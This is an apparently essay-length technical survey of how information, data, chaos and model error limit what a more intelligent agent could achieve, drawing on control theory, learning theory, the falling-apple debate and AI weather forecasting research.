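A controller that observes the system can outperform the best one that doesn't by at most the number of bits its action carries about the system. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, made explicit that "best" here means the best over every possible starting distribution, including ones quite unlike the case at hand.

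Their smallest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can flip or leave alone. Without observing the bit, the controller can't reduce its entropy, because a random bit is still random after being flipped. A controller that observes the bit can flip it only when it is 1, so the result is always 0. This uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, which is the most that one bit of information allows.

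The information a controller needs depends on the actions available to it. If the controller could also reset the bit to 0, it could do so whatever the bit's value and would not need a sensor.

The proof treats a closed-loop controller that has measured the state and chosen an action as an open-loop controller that always takes that action, but starting from a narrower range of states. The controller can therefore remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ from the uncertainty that remains after the measurement. The measurement has already removed $I(X;C)$ on average, so the total reduction is at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$.

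The theorem gives a maximum, and a controller may fall well short of it. Suppose the bit is 1 only 10% of the time and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. The sensor's reading carries about 0.21 bits of information, but the controller can't use it. When the sensor reads 1, the true value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so flipping the bit is no better than leaving it alone.

Sometimes poor reasoning causes the shortfall. Touchette and Lloyd study a controller that measures how far a quantity has strayed from its target and subtracts the reading. Suppose the deviation and the sensor's error both follow bell curves and are typically one unit. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the deviation. Subtracting the whole reading replaces the deviation with the sensor's error, which is typically just as large. Subtracting half the reading cuts the typical deviation to about 0.71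 units, which removes the full half bit of uncertainty. Reducing the deviation further would require a better sensor.

### Holding a chaotic system steady

A chaotic system is harder to control because its own motion keeps adding uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $rx(1-x)$. For many values of $r$, the gap between two nearby starting numbers grows by an average factor of $2^\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the map's expansion rate in bits.

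Suppose the controller can adjust $r$ slightly, but only among chaotic values. Without looking, the best it can do is choose the value with the slowest expansion, $\lambda_{\min}$, and uncertainty still grows by that many bits a step. To hold $x$ steady, the controller has to remove uncertainty as fast as the map creates it. By the theorem, it therefore needs

$$I(X;C) \ge \lambda_{\min}$$

at every step.

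Touchette and Lloyd checked this by simulating about 10,000 runs. In one case $r$ was about 3.78, which gives an expansion rate of 0.59 bits a step, so small differences in $x$ grow by a factor of about 1.5 each step. The controller estimated $x$ and, when $x was close to a target near 0.74, adjusted $r$ slightly in proportion to the distance between them. This kept $x$ in a narrow band around the target, and chaos returned as soon as the controller was switched off.

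When the sensor could place $x$ only within a cell of a certain width, the theoretical minimum width of the band was one and a half times that of the cell. In simulation, a simple rule produced a band only slightly wider than this, so even a superhuman controller with the same sensor could have done almost no better. With a different sensor, whose errors followed a bell curve, the same rule produced a band clearly wider than the theoretical minimum.

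What strikes me as most useful here for the ceiling argument is how little information the job takes.

Less than one bit of information per step is enough for a controller to steady a system that would otherwise soon become unpredictable, because the controller corrects each small error before it grows. An environment can therefore be hard to forecast but easy to control, as long as someone can keep observing and adjusting it.

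### One bit in, one bit out?

The theorem can be roughly summed up as "one bit in, one bit out". The researcher John Wentworth conjectured that a similar limit applies to steering in general, with each observed bit letting an agent steer by at most one extra bit.

Wentworth measured steering differently from Touchette and Lloyd, as the number of bits someone could learn about an agent's randomly drawn goal by looking only at the outcome of its actions. An agent that can bring about any of eight outcomes at will has three bits of steering, while one whose actions make no difference has none.

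The conjecture holds in a simple case that uses XOR, an operation that gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. Suppose the outcome is the XOR of the agent's action and a fair coin toss. An agent that can't see the coin gets 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever it does. Seeing the coin gives the agent one bit of information and one bit of control over the outcome, because it can then match the coin to get 0 or mismatch it to get 1.

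The conjecture fails when there is a password. Suppose a computer accepts a message of a million bits if it comes with the right 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs only zeros. An agent that doesn't know the password has one chance in $2^{50}$ of guessing it. Its steering is therefore about

$$2^{-50} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 10^{-9}\ \text{bits}$$

or a billionth of a bit. An agent that knows the password can produce almost any output it likes, which is about a million bits of steering. Fifty bits of knowledge have bought a million.

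This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, partly because they measure how *predictable* the outcome becomes, not how many different outcomes the agent could choose. An agent without the password can make the computer's output predictable by sending a message of all zeros, because the output will be zeros whether or not the agent guesses the password correctly. Knowing the password therefore gives the agent no extra control as measured by entropy.

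The uninformed agents used for comparison also differ. Wentworth's uninformed agent faces the same random password as the informed one. Touchette and Lloyd's benchmark covers all starting distributions, so it would include a case in which the password is certain to be the one the agent always types. Under that benchmark, an agent that never observes the password could sometimes steer by a million bits.

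The choice of benchmark matters even if entropy is the only measure. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, describes a system whose state is a string of five bits. If the controller names the string correctly, the system goes to 00000. Otherwise, it jumps at random to one of the other 31 strings. Suppose the string is equally likely to be either of two candidates, which is one bit of uncertainty. A controller that can see the string reduces the entropy to zero. One that has to guess is wrong half the time, and the entropy rises to about 3.5 bits. One bit of information therefore lowers the final entropy by about 3.5 bits compared with guessing in the same situation.

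The theorem still holds. A controller that doesn't observe the string can at best leave the entropy unchanged, which happens when the string is already certain. The benchmark is therefore zero, and the informed controller has removed one bit of entropy using one bit of information. But people deciding whether to pay for information usually want to know how much better they would do in their own situation, and the theorem doesn't limit that improvement to one bit of entropy per bit of information.

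*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a reply to Wentworth, argues that a little knowledge allows a lot of optimization only where the world is already set up for it. That seems right, and many parts of the world do work like a password. People build bank accounts, safes and chains of command so that a short message can have large effects. Ashby reckoned that Hitler's control over Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". This may be true as a count of how many separate things one person can regulate, but an order to invade Poland takes very few bits and has large effects.

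Some problems in nature are also like locks. Picking the right catalyst out of 4,096 candidates takes 12 bits of information, and the right one can make an industry possible. Intelligence may be very useful in such cases if it can narrow down the candidates before anyone runs a test. It can't help guess a random password, because there is no pattern to find. At a million guesses a second, finding a random 50-bit password would take about 18 years on average.

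### How much a perfect policy knows

A controller also needs to know what its actions do. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much of this knowledge a perfect policy contains.

They consider environments with $n$ states and $m$ actions. Each action in each state leads to the other states with certain probabilities, and the prior treats all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely. The agent always sees which state it is in, and its policy assigns one action to each state. Some states bring more reward than others. Harwood and colleagues proved that anyone who learns which policy earns the most reward thereby learns exactly

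$$n\log_2 m$$

bits about the environment. It doesn't matter which states bring the reward, as long as they aren't all equal, or whether the agent cares about the near future or the long run.

The proof uses symmetry. There are $m^n$ policies. If one of them is best in some environment, we can swap the effects of actions so that a different policy does exactly what the first one did. That policy is then best in the altered environment, which was just as likely as the original. Every policy therefore has the same chance of being best. Exact ties have probability zero, so identifying the best policy means picking out one of $m^n$ equally likely possibilities, which takes $n\log_2 m$ bits.

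With 3 states and 2 actions there are eight policies, and the best one carries 3 bits. With 1,000 states and 4 actions it carries 2,000 bits. Chess has $10^{44}$ or more positions, with perhaps 30 legal moves in a typical one (about 5 bits), so the formula gives something like $10^{45}$ bits, far more than all the world's computers could store.

But the chess figure is the size of a complete list of best moves, which a perfect player might not need. The uniform prior makes the best action in each state independent of the best action in every other, so knowing the right action in 999 states wouldn't help anyone find the right one in the thousandth, much as in the no-free-lunch theorems. Chess is different because a short program that followed every line of play to the end would always find a best move. It would need very little stored knowledge, though it would take an enormous amount of time.

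Harwood and colleagues also consider only exactly optimal policies, and leave open how much information a nearly optimal one must carry. The nearly optimal case is probably more practical, since no human or machine plays chess perfectly.

Ashby's law and Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limit what an agent can do with given sensors, actions and stored knowledge, but they don't account for how hard it is to compute the best policy. In chess, a beginner and a world champion see the same board, know the same rules and have the same legal moves, so both results give them the same ceiling. The champion still wins every game, because almost all the difference between chess players comes from how well they work out which move to play.

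## How much must be learned from data

A chess player knows from the rules what every move does before the game begins. Outside games, people mostly have to learn what their actions do by trying them or by watching someone else. There is a statistical minimum to how many observations this takes, and for some questions greater intelligence does not lower it.

### A slightly biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 51% of the time, and an observer has to decide which. The best method is to count the heads and answer "51%" if they make up more than 50.5% of the flips. After $n$ flips, the share of heads has a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and another 5% lie as far below it. For a 5% chance of error either way, 1.645 standard deviations therefore have to fit into the half-point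 between each coin's average and the cut-off:

$$1.645 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt n} = 0.005 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{1.645}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 27{,}000$$

Once the heads and tails are counted, their order adds no information about the bias, so a cleverer analysis of the same flips wouldn't help. An observer can use fewer flips by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This takes about 13,000 flips on average for the same error rates, which is the lowest average any stopping rule can achieve.

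The number of flips needed to tell two coins apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between their probabilities of heads. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time takes about 270 flips, and telling it from a 50.1% coin takes about 2.7 million. The required confidence matters much less, since cutting both error rates from 5% to 1% only doubles the number of flips.

The same arithmetic applies to medicine. If a treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 51%, a trial with these error rates needs about 54,000 patients in each of two groups. They can all take part at once, but if recovery takes a year to show, the trial takes at least a year.

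### Learning to classify and learning to act

A coin has one unknown number. Someone learning to sort medical scans into healthy and diseased has to find a whole rule, and the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning bounds how many labelled examples that takes. The learner picks a rule after seeing random examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule must get no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases wrong. If the learner knows that some rule in a given set is perfect, the number of examples it needs in the worst case is at least proportional to

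$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $d$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the set of rules is. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. A single cut-off on a scale ("diseased above this level") has $d = 1$, and a weighted sum of 100 measurements with a cut-off has $d = 101$. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) showed that some learner needs no more than this many examples, up to a constant factor.

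Learning takes many more examples if the labels are noisy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical bound, in which $\varepsilon^2$ replaces $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ means the extra error compared with the best rule in the set. Getting within one percentage point of the best rule then takes on the order of $10{,}000\,d$ examples instead of $100\,d$. The square arises for the same reason as in the coin calculation, because a learner that came this close to the best rule could also detect a slight bias in a coin.

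Some apparent noise is only a pattern that the learner can't express. Ben-David and colleagues study labels that follow a deterministic rule outside the learner's set. For some sets of rules, the learner still needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, as it would if the labels were random. For others, the number grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the set. A learner with a richer set of rules might be able to express the pattern, but a richer set usually has a larger $d$, which increases the number of examples needed.

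Learning to act is harder again, because the effects of an action can last. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, consider an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Each action in each state leads to other states with fixed but unknown probabilities, and brings a reward between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, where $\gamma$ is just below 1, so the most anyone can collect is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The learner may try any action in any state as often as it likes. To estimate the best achievable total within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, it needs a number of tries proportional to

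$$\frac{SA\,\log(SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The amount of data required grows slightly faster than the number of state-action pairs, and with the inverse square of the permitted error. It also grows with the cube of the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent considers. For a fixed absolute error, doubling the horizon therefore requires about eight times as much data. But the total reward at stake also grows with the horizon, so if the permitted error is a fixed *percentage* of that total, two of the three powers cancel and doubling the horizon only doubles the data required.

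Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, found gaps in the 2013 version of the proof that no learner can do better. They proved a replacement that covers learners that decide in advance how often to try each action, and showed that the number of tries given by the same formula, up to a large constant factor, is enough to find a good policy. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$, a permitted loss of 1% of the maximum total, and a 5% chance of failure, their theorems show that some environments require at least 1.4 million tries and that about 200 trillion are always enough. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how many tries a learner will need, though it describes well how the requirement grows.

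### What a cleverer learner can save

These bounds all describe the worst case for a learner that knows only which set of rules or environments it faces. Knowing more makes the set smaller. A doctor who already knows which three of the 100 measurements matter chooses among rules with $d = 4$ instead of 101, so the main term of the bound falls about 25-fold. The same is true of learning how to act. Someone who learns in one room that fire burns doesn't have to test it in every other room, although the formula above counts each room as a separate state. A better prior helps in such cases, as Laplace's rule did with the lopsided coins.

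A learner can also choose its experiments, which is called *active* learning. Suppose an engineer wants to know the pressure at which a type of pipe bursts. If the test pressures come at random, locating the threshold to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tests. An engineer who chooses the pressures can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, which takes only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ tests. For an accuracy of one part in a million, the engineer needs about 20 chosen tests, compared with about a million random ones. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this kind of threshold problem as its standard example of active learning.

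Active learning never needs more labels than passive learning, because an active learner can always request labels for random examples (*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, 2014). Its advantage depends on the problem, and noise can remove most of it. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) reports that the early guarantees for arbitrary noise improved on passive learning by at most a constant factor in the long run, but also gives conditions under which the improvement is far larger.

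*Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an example in which a learner can repeatedly halve the search range even though the answers are noisy. The learner repeats the question at the midpoint until it has estimated the probability of a "yes" to within 1/16, then discards half the range. The number of labels it needs grows only slightly faster than $\log N$, while a passive learner needs a number proportional to $N$.

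*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) describes a learner that can quickly find examples of a rare class by asking about extremely unusual inputs, provided the answers are perfect. An exponentially small amount of noise is enough to make all of those questions useless.

An agent can also reuse old data for a new goal. Zurek and Chen analyse a method that first builds a table of what each action does and then plans as if the table were correct. If the goal changes, the agent can keep the table and redo only the planning. Errors in the table cause problems for planning, but the agent needs no new experiments.

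Intelligence doesn't help much in learning about the coin, though. There is only one experiment, the results are random, and the flips can't be sped up. A clever observer might stop flipping and put the coin on a balance, but that is a different source of data.

### Physics from three frames of video

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that people are very far from making full use of the data they already have. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. After six weeks and about four million bits, the flickering stops, and the next message comes ten years later. Each message turns out to be something like a frame of video from a universe with different physics. With a decade to study each frame, people work out most of that physics from the first three, and the fifth looks almost exactly as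 they expected.

Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He accepts that there is a limit, because one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he says a limit can be very high, and that the people in the story are nowhere near it.

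The physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that two apples falling side by side speed up equally and don't visibly approach each other, which on its face is evidence against masses attracting each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (Titotal gives a tenth of this because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind.

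More video wouldn't help much either. Once twenty frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first is almost entirely predictable. Steady acceleration also fits many theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might simply pull on everything. To explain it by gravity, the machine has to suppose an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as anything in the picture. At the end, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass in the essay's pictures are computer graphics, made by programs that contain no law of gravity.

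Some readers defended Yudkowsky in the comments. One pointed out that Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same fall, so watching the apple can't distinguish them, and that Einstein's may look just as simple to a mind fluent in the mathematics. Others thought that an image holds far more bits than it takes to write down the laws of physics. But, as another reader replied, the machine would also have to infer that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, and those facts take more bits to describe than the laws do.

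I think the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's claim is about which hypotheses a superintelligence would think of, and titotal's best arguments are about which ones the data could confirm. A mind that knows enough geometry might well think of general relativity after three frames, along with a huge number of rivals that fit the frames equally well. It couldn't safely rely on general relativity until an experiment had ruled out those rivals. Similarly, each flip of the coin is one bit of data but supplies only about 0.0003 bits of evidence on whether the coin is fair.

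The story is weak evidence about how much people miss, since Yudkowsky decided how it would end. But titotal's reply doesn't show that people miss little. In it, titotal grants that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics from the same experiments far faster than people did.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, treats this as a question for economics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little from another pilot. In the same way, when intelligence is abundant, something else will be scarce. Amodei lists five candidates:

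- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- the need for data
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos
- constraints from humans, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei uses particle physics as an example of a field limited by data. Physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

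That exception matters because several of these limits hold only in the short run. A cleverer biologist can't make a mouse age faster, but might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Amodei expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so over time as it is used to find ways around them.

Amodei also gives reasons to think that biologists could get more from what they already know. He thinks that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that more researchers of great talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. These discoveries also tend to come from the same few people,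 which suggests skill more than luck.

This is better evidence than a story about flickering stars, but the tenfold figure is still a guess. CRISPR's usefulness is obvious in hindsight, and nobody counts the odd findings about bacteria that looked just as promising and led nowhere. Repeated success could also come partly from reputation and good equipment, although Amodei notes that many of the successful projects were small and poorly funded.

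### A model of search

Luuk's search model quantifies a mixture of good judgement and slow experiments. An agent picks the best hypothesis with probability $\beta$ and otherwise picks at random. The table shows how many tests two agents need on average per success.

| Productive share $r$ | Tests per success, $\beta = 0.1$ | Tests per success, $\beta = 0.9$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
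| 0.1 | 5.3 | 1.10 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 1.11 | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 1.11 | 8.9 |

In every row, the more capable agent needs barely more than one test per success, so almost all of the change in its advantage comes from the weaker agent.

Luuk's simulations add some realism: agents can test certain hypotheses only after confirming others, and in the harder settings nine out of ten hypotheses are sure to be useless. When each test took one unit of time, the agent with $\beta = 0.1$ finished in 90.3 units on average and the one with $\beta = 0.9$ in 10.5. When each test took 100 units, in a somewhat more complex environment, the averages were 8,753 and 979. If a unit is a day, the first agent took about 24 years and the second less than three. Across the four settings where testing was the only source of delay, the more capable agent was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast.

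Slow tests therefore lengthen both agents' times but leave the ratio between them much the same. Even an agent that always made the best available choice took 902 units. This weakens the hope that a superintelligence would cure a disease within days, but in a race against a weaker rival, the ratio is what matters.

The advantage can never exceed 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), however complex the environment. This cap depends on the 0-to-1 scale for ability. Unlike a real beginner, an agent with $\beta = 0.1$ goes straight to the best hypothesis a tenth of the time, even if only one hypothesis in a billion is any good.

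Suppose we measure ability instead by how far an agent can narrow the field of hypotheses before testing. If one hypothesis in a million is productive, an agent that can rule out all but a thousandth of the field, while keeping the good one, needs about a thousand tests. An agent that can narrow the field a million-fold needs only one, which is a thousandfold advantage. The gap could be larger still between more unequal agents in a larger field with equally rare successes. Both agents still need at least one test, so Luuk's minimum time still holds on this measure, but the cap on the advantage doesn't.

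Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, which the simulation leaves out, but argues that testing many hypotheses at once would reduce the number of tests needed only by a constant factor. The bursting pipe is a counterexample, because the saving grows with the number of possible thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds, checking them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, while repeatedly halving the range takes 10. With a million, the first method takes about 500,000 tests and the second takes 20.

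## How far ahead an unpredictable world can be planned

An agent can know exactly how its environment works and still be unable to predict what will happen. In a chaotic system like the logistic map, small errors grow until the forecast is no better than a guess. Forecasting such a system is the ceiling argument's clearest example of a task where more intelligence soon stops helping.

### The prediction horizon

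Suppose an agent measures the starting point with an error of $\varepsilon_0$, errors grow by a factor of $g$ per step, and the agent's plan can tolerate an error of up to $\varepsilon_{\max}$. After $n$ steps the error is $\varepsilon_0 g^n$, so the forecast is good enough for

$$n = \frac{\log(\varepsilon_{\max}/\varepsilon_0)}{\log g}$$

steps. This is the *prediction horizon*. Each extra step requires a measurement $g$ times as precise, so, as Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out, better measurement brings only logarithmic returns.

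Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated $g$ for a simplified pinball table. It has three round disks of radius $R = 2$ cm, at least $L = 5$ cm apart, and the ball bounces between them without friction. Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart, both about to hit the same disk nearly head-on. Because the disk is curved, its surface is tilted by an angle of $d/R$ more for one ball than for the other. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of $2d/R$ to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are about

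$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

apart. Glancing hits separate them faster, so five is the minimum.

If two balls start an atom's width ($10^{-10}$ m) apart, they are 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball would hit the centre of the next disk, the other would miss it.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
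| 0.01 mm | 4.7 |
| An atom's width | 11.9 |
| A thousandth of an atom's width | 16.2 |

A thousandfold better measurement adds only about four bounces.

Heninger says that quantum mechanics makes it impossible in principle to place the ball more precisely than an atom's width. This is too strict for an 80-gram pinball, because the uncertainty principle requires an error of only about $10^{-17}$ m in its position as it travels from one disk to the next. That would raise the limit to about 22 bounces. The atoms on the surfaces of the ball and disks vibrate by far more than $10^{-17}$ m, so an atom's width is still a reasonable practical limit. Even with the looser limit, ten more bounces require ten million times the precision, which illustrates Heninger's point.

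The formula describes an agent that already reasons perfectly from its measurements, so thinking harder about the same measurements can't extend the horizon. But intelligence could change all three quantities in the formula. Better instruments reduce $\varepsilon_0$ and a plan that tolerates larger errors raises $\varepsilon_{\max}$, though the horizon grows only logarithmically with either improvement. Finding a part of the system where errors grow slowly, so that $g$ is smaller, can help far more. If $g$ were 1.1 instead of 5, someone who knew the ball's position to the nearest millimetre could predict about 31 bounces.

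### Weather forecasts

Weather is the classic real-world example of chaos, and forecasters check their errors every day. Forecasts of day-to-day weather are currently useful up to about ten days ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction in the error of the starting data would extend this to about 15 days outside the tropics. This gain of about five days fits the formula if errors double every day and a half.

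By the same formula, each further tenfold improvement would add another five days, with no limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect less: errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose errors take eight days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, four days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next size down, then two days, then one, and so on. However small the original error, it would reach the largest systems in less than 16 days. This finite limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Meteorologists have usually put it at about two weeks, although some detailed simulations suggest about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

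AI has recently improved practical forecasts. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from an AI model that learns from past weather, alongside those from its physics-based model. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the AI model's errors are typically 5–15% lower, and that it can forecast rain half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. It's worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones. For large-scale conditions high in the atmosphere, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) puts AI models' gain in forecast range at about a third of a day.

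Some comparisons favour AI, but *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points) was substantially better than its AI ensemble at every range studied. Statistical corrections removed much of the difference. So AI has extended useful forecasts by a day at most. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes forecasting three or four weeks ahead as still very challenging.

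### Has AI moved the limit itself?

Vonich and Hakim think the two-week limit may be wrong. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to forecast past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecast match the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the average ten-day error by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, some skill lasted for 33 days. They argue that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales.

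But a real forecaster doesn't know the outcome in advance, and the adjustments had to be very fine. Adjusting forecasts much beyond 14 days required numbers with more than about seven digits of precision, and no network of weather stations and satellites could measure the whole atmosphere that precisely. The improved starting conditions reduced GraphCast's errors on the fourth day by 62%, but those of a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%.

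Later work by the same researchers weakens their case. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and instead tuned GraphCast to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced errors over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's error reduction then fell from 79% to 31%. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit, because some of it may be overfitting.

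AI models are also a doubtful test of a limit that comes from the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect*, found that none of the models they tested reproduced it in a physically consistent way. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained one network to predict past weather from present weather, and its predictions remained skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for an ordinary forecast. By contrast, running the equations of physics backwards should fail almost at once, because friction and mixing erase small details the calculation would need to recover.

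These models seem to forecast better because they miss the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of a network trained on everything. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward a day at a time is skilful for 9.3 days, compared with 2 days for the version that steps forward an hour at a time. The hourly version also builds on its own output 24 times as often, which may explain part of the difference. To predict where a storm will be next week, learning the average effect of small clouds may work better than following each one.

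None of this shows that the limit is much longer than two weeks. If today's forecasts reach ten days and the limit is around 15, even a perfect forecaster could predict only about five days further ahead. That is a low ceiling in the original argument's sense, at least for predicting the weather on a particular day.

### Planning with a flawed model

Forecasts can also fail in worlds that aren't chaotic, because errors in an agent's model of the world add up as it plans further ahead. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis showed that an agent with a flawed model can get better long-run results by planning less far ahead.

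Suppose an agent tries each action $n$ times in each state and then plans from the resulting table of estimates, as in Zurek and Chen's method. It cares about discounted rewards over a horizon of $H$ steps but plans over a horizon of $h$. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, then with high probability the agent loses at most

$$(H-h) + 2h^2 e$$

compared with the best possible policy. Here $e$ reflects the error in its estimates and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The first term is the cost of ignoring the more distant future, and the second is the cost of relying on a flawed model.

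If $e$ is fixed, the bound is lowest when $h = 1/(4e)$. For $e = 0.01$, this means planning 25 steps ahead, even if the agent cares about the next 100. Raising this to 100 steps would require $e$ to be four times smaller, which takes about 16 times as much data. $e$ also rises a little with $h$, because more policies can look best over a longer horizon, and with little data some of them will look good only by chance. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of small random environments. With little data, a medium horizon did better than a very short or very long one, and the best horizon grew with more data.

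This is a good reason for a poorly informed agent not to make long plans. But it also means that planning further ahead becomes more useful as an agent's model improves. Someone who compares only planners with poor models might wrongly conclude that looking far ahead is never worthwhile.

Even with a perfect model, an agent may not need to look far ahead. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan studied 155 environments without randomness, taken from common tests of machine learning such as Atari games. Their method considers every sequence of the next $k$ actions. After each sequence, it plays on with random moves $m$ times and averages the scores. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the whole process at the next step. The *effective horizon* is the smallest value of

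$$k + \log_A m$$

that reliably finds the best policy, where $A$ is the number of actions available. With four actions, looking one step ahead and playing on 256 times gives $1 + 4 = 5$. Each decision then takes $4^5 = 1{,}024$ random playouts. By comparison, a 100-step game with four actions has about $10^{60}$ possible sequences.

In many of the environments, looking one step ahead was enough, because the action that did best when followed by random play was also the best when followed by perfect play. Standard learning algorithms tended to succeed in these environments and fail in the others. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, a 2024 follow-up, found that a few steps of similar planning also solved many environments that do involve chance.

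This supports the ceiling argument in one respect, because if looking one step ahead already finds the best action, looking further can't improve on it. But designers usually make video games that people can learn by trial and error, with rewards scattered along the way. In a subtle chess position, by contrast, playing random moves is a poor way to tell who is winning.

### Looking again and correcting

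Heninger's player has no influence on the ball once it is among the disks. Suppose instead that the player can see the ball after every bounce and nudge it back on course, with an error of 0.1 mm each time. The error grows to about 0.5 mm by the next disk, where the player corrects it again. The player can keep this up indefinitely, while one who launches the ball with atomic precision and then only watches loses track of it after 12 bounces. (Touchette and Lloyd's theorem implies that the corrections must use at least about 2.3 bits of information per bounce.)

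An agent that gets feedback can plan well beyond its prediction horizon, which limits how long it can go without looking. A player who can place the ball to within 0.01 mm has to check it at least every four bounces. Similarly, AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties grow.

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer, because it amplifies deliberate pushes as well as errors. To move the ball 1 cm to one side five bounces later, a player needs to nudge it by only about 0.003 mm now. But the player has to know the ball's position more precisely than that, or the result will be random. Small pushes therefore let an agent strongly influence the near future, but it has almost no control beyond its prediction horizon unless it keeps checking and pushing.

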